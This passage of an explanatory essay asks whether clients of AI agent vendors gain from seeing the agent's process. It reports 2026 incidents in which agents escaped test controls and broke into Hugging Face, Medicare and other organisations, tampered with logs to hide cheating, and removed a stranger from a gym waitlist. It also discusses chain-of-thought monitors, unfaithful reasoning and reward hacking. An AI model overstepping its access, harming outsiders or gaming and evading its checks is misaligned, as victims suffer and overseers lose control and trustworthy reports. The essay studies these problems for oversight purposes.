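Other faults are visible only to someone who has the right file to compare with the artifact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. A client would have received working code that might belong to someone else.

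### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit software to retrieve a secret string. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched for solutions. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

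Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

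On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led to a separate investigation. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them on July 20. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

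The incident closely resembles the example of the two identical files. Many agents had found the correct flag days earlier by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader checked only the flag, so OpenAI concluded that the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score". An agent that stopped after finding the flag and one that went on to attack Hugging Face could submit the same string and receive the same score.

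Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Some had tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept their cheating. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review covered only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had asked for.

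### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

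Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed anything.

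The Medicare incident began while an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was doing ordinary research on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

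*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems missed an OpenAI agent's break-in to a Medicare portal. OpenAI had documented the break-in by August 12 but didn't tell the government until September 10. The defence minister said the portal held aggregated data, not individual medical records. A client who had ordered the agent's research might have received a good report that showed no sign of the break-in.

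Between July 25 and 28, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American reports that the actions included contacting people with malicious files and planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026).

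Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes another case, involving a real user. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class and then to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered it could cancel other people's places and removed a stranger from the list. The man knew this only because the agent told him. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that when he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't.

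| Incident | Who discovered it | Evidence | Time from the activity to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Security monitoring at both companies | Days for Hugging Face; about nine days before OpenAI recognised its agents' role |
| Claude test runs | Anthropic | Records of past runs | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Review of past runs | At most 54 days; the government heard after 83 |
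| AISI test runs | AISI | Its own investigation | At most 11 days |
| Gym waiting list | The user | The agent's message | Almost immediately |

Nobody reports discovering any of these incidents from an agent's final answer. A client of an opaque vendor cannot see the vendor's records, so it would learn of such an incident only if the vendor, a victim or the agent disclosed it.

These incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it in work that a client has bought. Most were tests or internal runs for which the laboratories had reduced the safeguards, and several of the tests told the model to break into something. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, but the company measured this itself, on one kind of task.

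Ordinary office work can also lead to such behaviour. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open. It tried to exploit an internal OpenAI service to reach them.

### Benchmarks that count side effects

Side effects are easier to count in a simulated world, where the tester controls everything. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) gives agents tasks in nine imitation apps, including email and payments. Its tests inspect the apps' databases after each run, and the agent fails if it hasn't completed the task or has changed something it shouldn't have. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder ones.

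*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for customer service. An agent that sends the right reply but cancels the wrong order fails. But a single pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that did too little from one that did damage.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) grades agents' safety and helpfulness separately. One language model imitated the tools and others did the grading. Even the safest agent took risky actions in 23.9% of cases, though the researchers had chosen tasks where such actions were likely. All these scores are for old models, so they are now less useful than the methods.

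### What the client can watch

A client can make the same before-and-after comparison for its own accounts. Before the job, it lists the users, access keys, forwarding rules and regular payments in every account the agent can reach. Afterwards, it lists them again and asks the vendor to explain any unexpected difference.

The firm should also issue a separate login for each vendor and job. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for an internal service, and sharing a credential makes it harder to tell which agent did what. With separate logins, the firm's logs record which data each vendor opened. A login from an unfamiliar network may reveal a subcontractor, and a login after delivery shows that someone kept the password. The firm should store these logs where the agent can't change them.

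*Marked data* can reveal a leak. The firm adds invented customers to the list it sends each vendor and gives every one an email address it uses nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at one of these addresses, the firm knows which vendor's copy leaked. Suppose whoever obtains the list writes to a random 5% of the addresses. One marked address then has a 5% chance of exposing the leak, and 20 have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the recipient never writes to anyone, the firm won't detect the leak this way. The firm also has to exclude the invented customers from any totals it asks the vendor to calculate.

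Invoices and card statements show what an agent has spent from the client's accounts, but not what the vendor spent from its own or whether it paid a subcontractor.

Victims may contact the client, but only if they notice the harm and know who hired the agent. The firm can require the agent to identify itself and give a contact address whenever it uses another organisation's system. Someone also has to read the messages promptly. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to a public address for security reports, and the responsible agency's staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard only after nine days. The contract should also set a deadline for the vendor to report incidents, since OpenAI waited at least four weeks after documenting the Medicare incident before reporting it.

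### Limiting what the agent can do

Most of these signs appear only after the harm is done, so it is better to limit the agent's permissions beforehand. Each permission should cover only what the job needs and expire when the job ends. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer whose agent emailed him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts.

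Giving an agent narrow tools is safer than giving it a full account. Zhu and Cai point out that a service can check and record each request when the agent has to ask for a named operation with specific inputs. This is harder when the agent works through a mouse and keyboard. The firm could therefore offer an operation such as "read total sales for one month" instead of the password to its accounting system. It should also remove customers' names from anything it sends, so the agent can't leak them.

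The agent can work on a copy of the web shop with invented orders. The firm then inspects the changes and installs them itself. If the agent deletes the copy's database, the firm loses only the copy.

A person should have to approve any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, gave similar advice after the gym incident. The person should see the exact email or payment, not the agent's description of it, and the firm's own software should then send it. The man at the gym had agreed to move up the list, but not to remove someone else from it. If the firm asks staff to approve every small step, they will probably start approving without looking, as the overloaded code reviewers did.

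These limits protect only the systems that the client controls. A vendor's agent has its own internet connection, so it could attack a statistics portal whatever permissions the heat-pump firm withheld. The firm could require the agent to work on the firm's own machine, with access only to approved websites. Many vendors would refuse, because this would expose their methods. One barrier may also not be enough. OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment by finding unknown flaws in it, and OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers.

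The client can also avoid giving the agent a reason to break in. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they tried. A contract that pays for a table of 200 figures only if it is complete creates a similar problem when some of the figures aren't public. The client should let the agent mark a figure as "not publicly available", with a list of the places it searched, and pay for that answer too.

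## How much does seeing the process add?

A vendor that let clients follow the work would expose its methods and suppliers, and would charge for that. Whether a client should pay depends on how much the client would learn beyond what the artifact already shows. Economists partly answered this question for human workers in 1979, but the evidence on AI agents is recent and still changing.

### When an extra signal is worth having

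*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers an employer who can't see what a worker does, only a result that depends partly on the work and partly on luck. Suppose the employer can also observe another signal, such as a supervisor's report. The *informativeness principle* states that the signal is worth using in the contract exactly when it contains information about the worker's action that the result doesn't.

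In symbols, let *a* be what the agent does, *x* the result and *y* the extra signal. Let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together if the agent does *a*. The signal is worthless when this probability splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*).

The action appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain *y*, so once the client knows *x*, learning *y* can't change its opinion of what the agent did. Statisticians call *x* a *sufficient statistic* in this case. If the probability doesn't split this way, both parties do better under some contract that uses both *x* and *y* than under the best contract that uses *x* alone.

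Suppose the vendor of the heat-pump report either searches properly or invents many of the figures. An honest report passes the firm's spot check 90% of the time and an invented one 50% of the time. The firm could add one of two signals:

- A reviewer who knows only whether the report passed calls it "good" or "poor". The reviewer says "good" after 80% of passes and 30% of failures, whatever the vendor did.
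- A log kept by someone other than the vendor records whether the agent opened the cited pages. It shows that the agent did so for 95% of honest reports and 20% of invented ones, regardless of the spot check.

| What the firm sees | Chance if the vendor searched | Chance if it invented figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, "good" | 72% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Pass, "poor" | 18% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Fail, "good" | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |
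| Fail, "poor" | 7% | 35% | 0.2 |
| Pass, pages opened | 85.5% | 10% | 8.6 |
| Pass, pages not opened | 4.5% | 40% | 0.11 |
| Fail, pages opened | 9.5% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Fail, pages not opened | 0.5% | 40% | 0.01 |

The reviewer's opinion never changes the ratio, so it adds no information. The log changes the ratio a great deal because it records whether the agent opened the pages. A report that passed is probably honest if the agent opened them and probably invented if it didn't.

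The log also makes penalties fairer. Suppose inventing figures saves the vendor $40 and the firm penalises every failed check. The penalty must then be at least $100 to deter cheating, because a cheat is 40 percentage points more likely to fail than an honest vendor. An honest vendor loses an average of $10 per report. If the firm penalises a failed report only when the log shows that the agent didn't open the pages, the penalty must be about $101. An honest vendor then pays it only once in 200 reports, or 51 cents per report on average. A rich vendor that cares only about averages could add the $10 to its price, so the log matters more to a vendor that dislikes risk, as Holmstrom's worker does, or that can't afford large penalties.

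The client doesn't have to inspect the agent's process every time. Holmstrom points out that a signal keeps some of its value if the employer consults it only after a bad result or at random, and that either rule saves money.

The informativeness principle doesn't show how much a signal is worth. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) notes that this value is hard to calculate and to weigh against the cost of better information. The principle's original proof also relies on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that isn't always valid, but *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that a broader version holds in almost all cases.

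The example assumes that someone other than the vendor keeps the log, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a remote agent. A vendor that writes its own log can record "page opened" beside every invented figure. The log then looks the same whether the vendor opened the pages or not, and the ratios in the last four rows return to 1.8 and 0.2.

### Watching can distort the work

The worker in Holmstrom's model had only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Their model supports this concern. A worker divides limited attention among the parts of a job, so rewarding one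 part draws attention away from the rest. If an important part is hard enough to measure, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

If the heat-pump firm pays for each figure that matches its source, the vendor has reason to spend its computing budget on figures and skimp on the assessment. A log doesn't remove this problem and can add to it. If the firm pays for thorough research and measures it by pages opened, the vendor will have its agent open many pages, whether or not they improve the research.

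Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. The firm could order the figures from one vendor, with payment tied to a spot check, and the assessment from another for a fixed fee. This works only if the second vendor will do a decent job without a bonus.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found a different problem, which arises when the worker wants to look skilled. In Prat's example, the world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and an expert has to choose the matching number. Half the experts are skilled and always recognise state 1 but can only guess in state 0, while the others guess in both states. The experts don't know which kind they are, and they care only about the client's opinion of their skill.

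If the client sees only whether the choice was right, experts do best by following their own impression. They are right 75% of the time in state 1 and 50% of the time in state 0, or 62.5% overall. If the client also sees whether they chose 0 or 1, the client knows that an expert who chose 0 in state 1 can't be able, while in state 0 the client learns nothing about ability from either choice. Choosing 1 is therefore never worse for an expert's reputation and sometimes better, so every expert chooses 1. Only half of them are right, and the client can no longer tell who is able.

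A watched research agent might similarly open the ministry and trade-association pages expected of a careful researcher, and ignore an odd but useful lead on an installers' forum. Although a language model has no career to protect, its vendor's reputation is at stake, and developers create the same pressure when they reward a model for how its work looks.

Prat's result assumes that the expert is rewarded through reputation and has no contract tied to results. The distortion also weakens as the consequences become easier to observe, because an expert who acts only to look competent risks being found wrong. Seeing the process is therefore safest where the client can already check the result well. Prat also concludes that a client shouldn't see the actions before it can see their consequences. The heat-pump firm could follow this advice by leaving the log sealed until it has checked the figures,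 but then nobody at the firm could stop a harmful action while the agent was working.

### Feedback on steps and on answers

AI researchers had a similar debate about training. A developer can reward a model for its final answer (*outcome feedback*) or grade each step of the solution (*process feedback*).

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using primary-school math problems. Both produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and feedback on answers needed fewer labels. But models trained only on answers more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. Feedback on steps, or from a learned checker that imitated it, helped reduce the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% for the best earlier method to 3.4%.

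A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that process feedback improved final answers too. They used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. When a checker trained on these labels chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. A checker trained on final answers reached 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%.

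The two studies differ on whether marking steps gives more right answers, probably because one used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Later work weakened the case for marking steps. DeepSeek trained R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, to reason mainly with rewards for final answers. It listed step-by-step scoring among its failed attempts, partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from steps if the training data cover enough of the possible behaviour, although learning from outcomes may need more data as tasks get longer.

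These results are about how to build an agent, while a client is only buying its work. But Uesato and colleagues' finding about right answers reached through faulty reasoning still matters to a client that wants to reuse a method. If a market total is right because two errors cancelled out, the client can use it this year, but the same calculation may give a wrong total next year.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

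Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone don't show.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by ending the tests early or skipping them. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. In the earlier formula for accepted artifacts, this lowers the false acceptance rate from 40% to 5%. If one run in ten involved cheating and the monitors raised no false alarms, the share of accepted runs with cheating would fall from 4.3% to 0.6%. However, the test covered only one family of cheats, and the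 model is now old.

OpenAI followed this in December 2025 with a broader set of tests, in *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of innocent ones it passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. As before, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Most of the leading models tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and monitoring was generally easier when models reasoned for longer.

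*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) looked for agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Seeing an agent's reasoning helped when the agent stated the second task there but its tool calls showed no sign of it. The study still used action-only monitoring as its main method, because the reasoning may be unavailable or misleading.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers several times. Action-only monitors again scored much lower than monitors that read the reasoning. In some examples from a small model, extra passes shortened the final answer and removed the explanation of what had influenced it, although the reasoning still contained that explanation. A client that relies on a finished report for this explanation depends on the agent to include it.

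A perfect checker wouldn't need to see the agent's reasoning to find a fault that is fully contained in the output. This follows from the model in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), where the property of interest, such as whether code cheats on its tests, depends only on the task and the output, so the output is sufficient in Holmstrom's sense. Reading the reasoning helps in practice because real checkers miss faults that are present in the output. None of this applies to side effects that leave no trace in the output.

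Monitoring can also take more computation than the work itself. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that read an agent's reasoning before each action. Even in the best case, the monitor used four to eight times as much computation as the agent's own turn. For agents that activate only part of their model at each step, it used 41 to 64 times as much. Each call to the monitor took about 33 seconds. A market report that required 100 actions would take 55 minutes longer if the agent had to wait for approval before each one. Checking the same actions in batches would use about five minutes of processor time.

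Another method in the same study takes much less computation. It computes a warning score from the model's internal numerical state in less than a thousandth of a second. A client can't use this method from outside because it requires direct access to the running model.

### How reliable is the reasoning as evidence?

Reasoning that a monitor can read may not accurately describe what drove the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties. Reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect dangerous actions, *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *consistent* if it matches that answer. A model could write out a plan for a safe reply and then produce a harmful one.

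In the best-known test of faithfulness, a client reading a model's reasoning would usually not have learned what decided its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

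The result may be less worrying for complicated misbehaviour. A model can use a hint without thinking about it in words, but it is harder to plan a break-in with many steps that way. Anwar and colleagues cite Emmons and others, who argue that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task can't be done without it.

Even then, the reasoning may not contain what the monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can help only if it carries information about the output, but that carrying such information isn't enough. An agent might reason in detail about how to arrange the tables in a report without mentioning where the numbers came from. An ideal monitor that reads the reasoning gains between zero and √(2*I*) in accuracy over one that reads only the task, where *I* measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property in question beyond what the task reveals.

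Real monitors fall short of this ideal for two reasons. A monitor may misinterpret what the agent's reasoning means for its output (the *information gap*), or it may interpret the reasoning correctly but misjudge whether the output has the fault (*elicitation error*). Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more for current models. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap, but it brings back the risk that the monitor shares the agent's mistakes. It also isn't possible for a client that doesn't know which model did the work.

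A monitor's success at reading one model's reasoning on one task only weakly predicts its success on other tasks. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning with how easily a monitor could use that reasoning. The relationship varied with the instruction and with what the monitor was looking for. Several studies have found that reasoning can become less revealing during training, sometimes without any pressure to hide anything.

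In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. The detection rates from 2025 may therefore be too optimistic for the newest agents. The trend isn't inevitable, since Anwar and colleagues kept reasoning informative in their experiments by rewarding reasoning that helped predict the output. But a client can't see how a vendor trained its model, so the client would need recent test results for that specific agent.

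### Between a closed box and full access

Vendors and clients can agree on something between the artifact alone and a complete record.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log without reasoning | Pages opened, queries, payments, hand-overs | Why the agent acted, and anything outside the log | Exposes sources and suppliers |
| Redacted trace | Selected steps and reasoning | Whatever the vendor removed | Redaction, and doubt about the gaps |
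| Trusted third party sees everything | A verdict or summary | The trace itself | The auditor's fee and a further risk of leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | Findings from people with access to the vendor's systems and staff | Matters outside the agreed scope | Skilled staff and the vendor's cooperation |

An *action log* would have shown many of the side effects hidden from outsiders in the 2026 incidents. Its value depends on who records it. A gateway that carries all the agent's traffic can record every site it contacts, and a data provider can record every query, without relying on the agent's account. Tomašev and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the agent reports events such as reaching a checkpoint or running short of resources. Like A2A's status updates, these reports are only the vendor's statements.

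A *redacted trace* lets the vendor remove trade secrets and personal data, but also anything embarrassing. To limit this, the vendor could deliver a hash of every step along with the artifact. An auditor would then see randomly chosen steps in full and check them against the hashes to detect any later changes. This spot check would probably miss a single bad step. The hashes also can't reveal a step that the vendor left out from the start, although attestation could help by showing which program recorded the trace.

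A *trusted third party* can act as auditor, reading the whole trace and giving the client only a verdict. This protects the vendor's methods, but the client has to trust the auditor's competence and independence. When vendors subcontract, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each company sign a report on the agent it hired, stating for example that a subtask was completed with a quality score of 0.87. The client then monitors how well its vendor monitors others, and an outside body can certify the vendor's monitoring.

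*Embedded evaluators* work inside the vendor's organisation, where they can question staff and look at records that nobody thought to put in a report. METR's investigators did this briefly at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, though only for the period OpenAI had chosen. Embedding an evaluator costs too much for a single $100 market report and makes sense only when the findings cover a vendor's work for many clients.

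### Should a client insist on process access?

The case against insisting on access to the process is that a client buys a result. If a check catches wrong results at a known rate however the vendor produced them, as Freivalds' test does, a record of the process adds no information about whether the result is correct. A vendor can stage a record, a model's reasoning may leave out what mattered, and reading it all can cost more than the work. Watching may also make the work worse by rewarding agents for looking careful. A client would do better to order work in a form it can test. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of its changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through screens. Clients who don't demand access also have more vendors to choose from, including those with the most valuable methods to protect.

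The case for insisting on seeing the process is strongest when the work is long or a mistake would be serious. A long job involves hundreds of choices, and the artifact may reflect only a few of them. If each of 200 actions had a 0.1% chance of crossing a line the client cares about, 18% of jobs would include at least one such action, and every artifact could still be perfect. A monitor can stop a payment or a break-in before it happens, while a check after delivery comes too late. Outcome checks also become less useful when agents learn to satisfy them, as coding agents did with visible tests. On this view, a client that accepts consequential work without seeing the process is trusting the vendor to notice and report any harm.

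The first argument is convincing for faults in the artifact that a client can reliably test for. It fails for side effects, because even a better test of the artifact can't reveal them. The second argument shows that somebody needs to see the process, but that person doesn't have to be the client and doesn't always need to see the agent's reasoning. A log of actions, recorded outside the vendor's control, can show that an agent contacted a server it should not have, whatever the agent wrote about its motives. The reasoning is most useful when the actions are ambiguous or when a monitor has to intervene before the agent acts.

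For the heat-pump report, a gateway log held by an auditor would probably be enough. The auditor could open it for a random one in ten jobs, and whenever the spot check failed or another organisation complained. If the firm later let the agent make payments or change the live web shop, it would have more reason to require a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before each such action, even if each check took 33 seconds.
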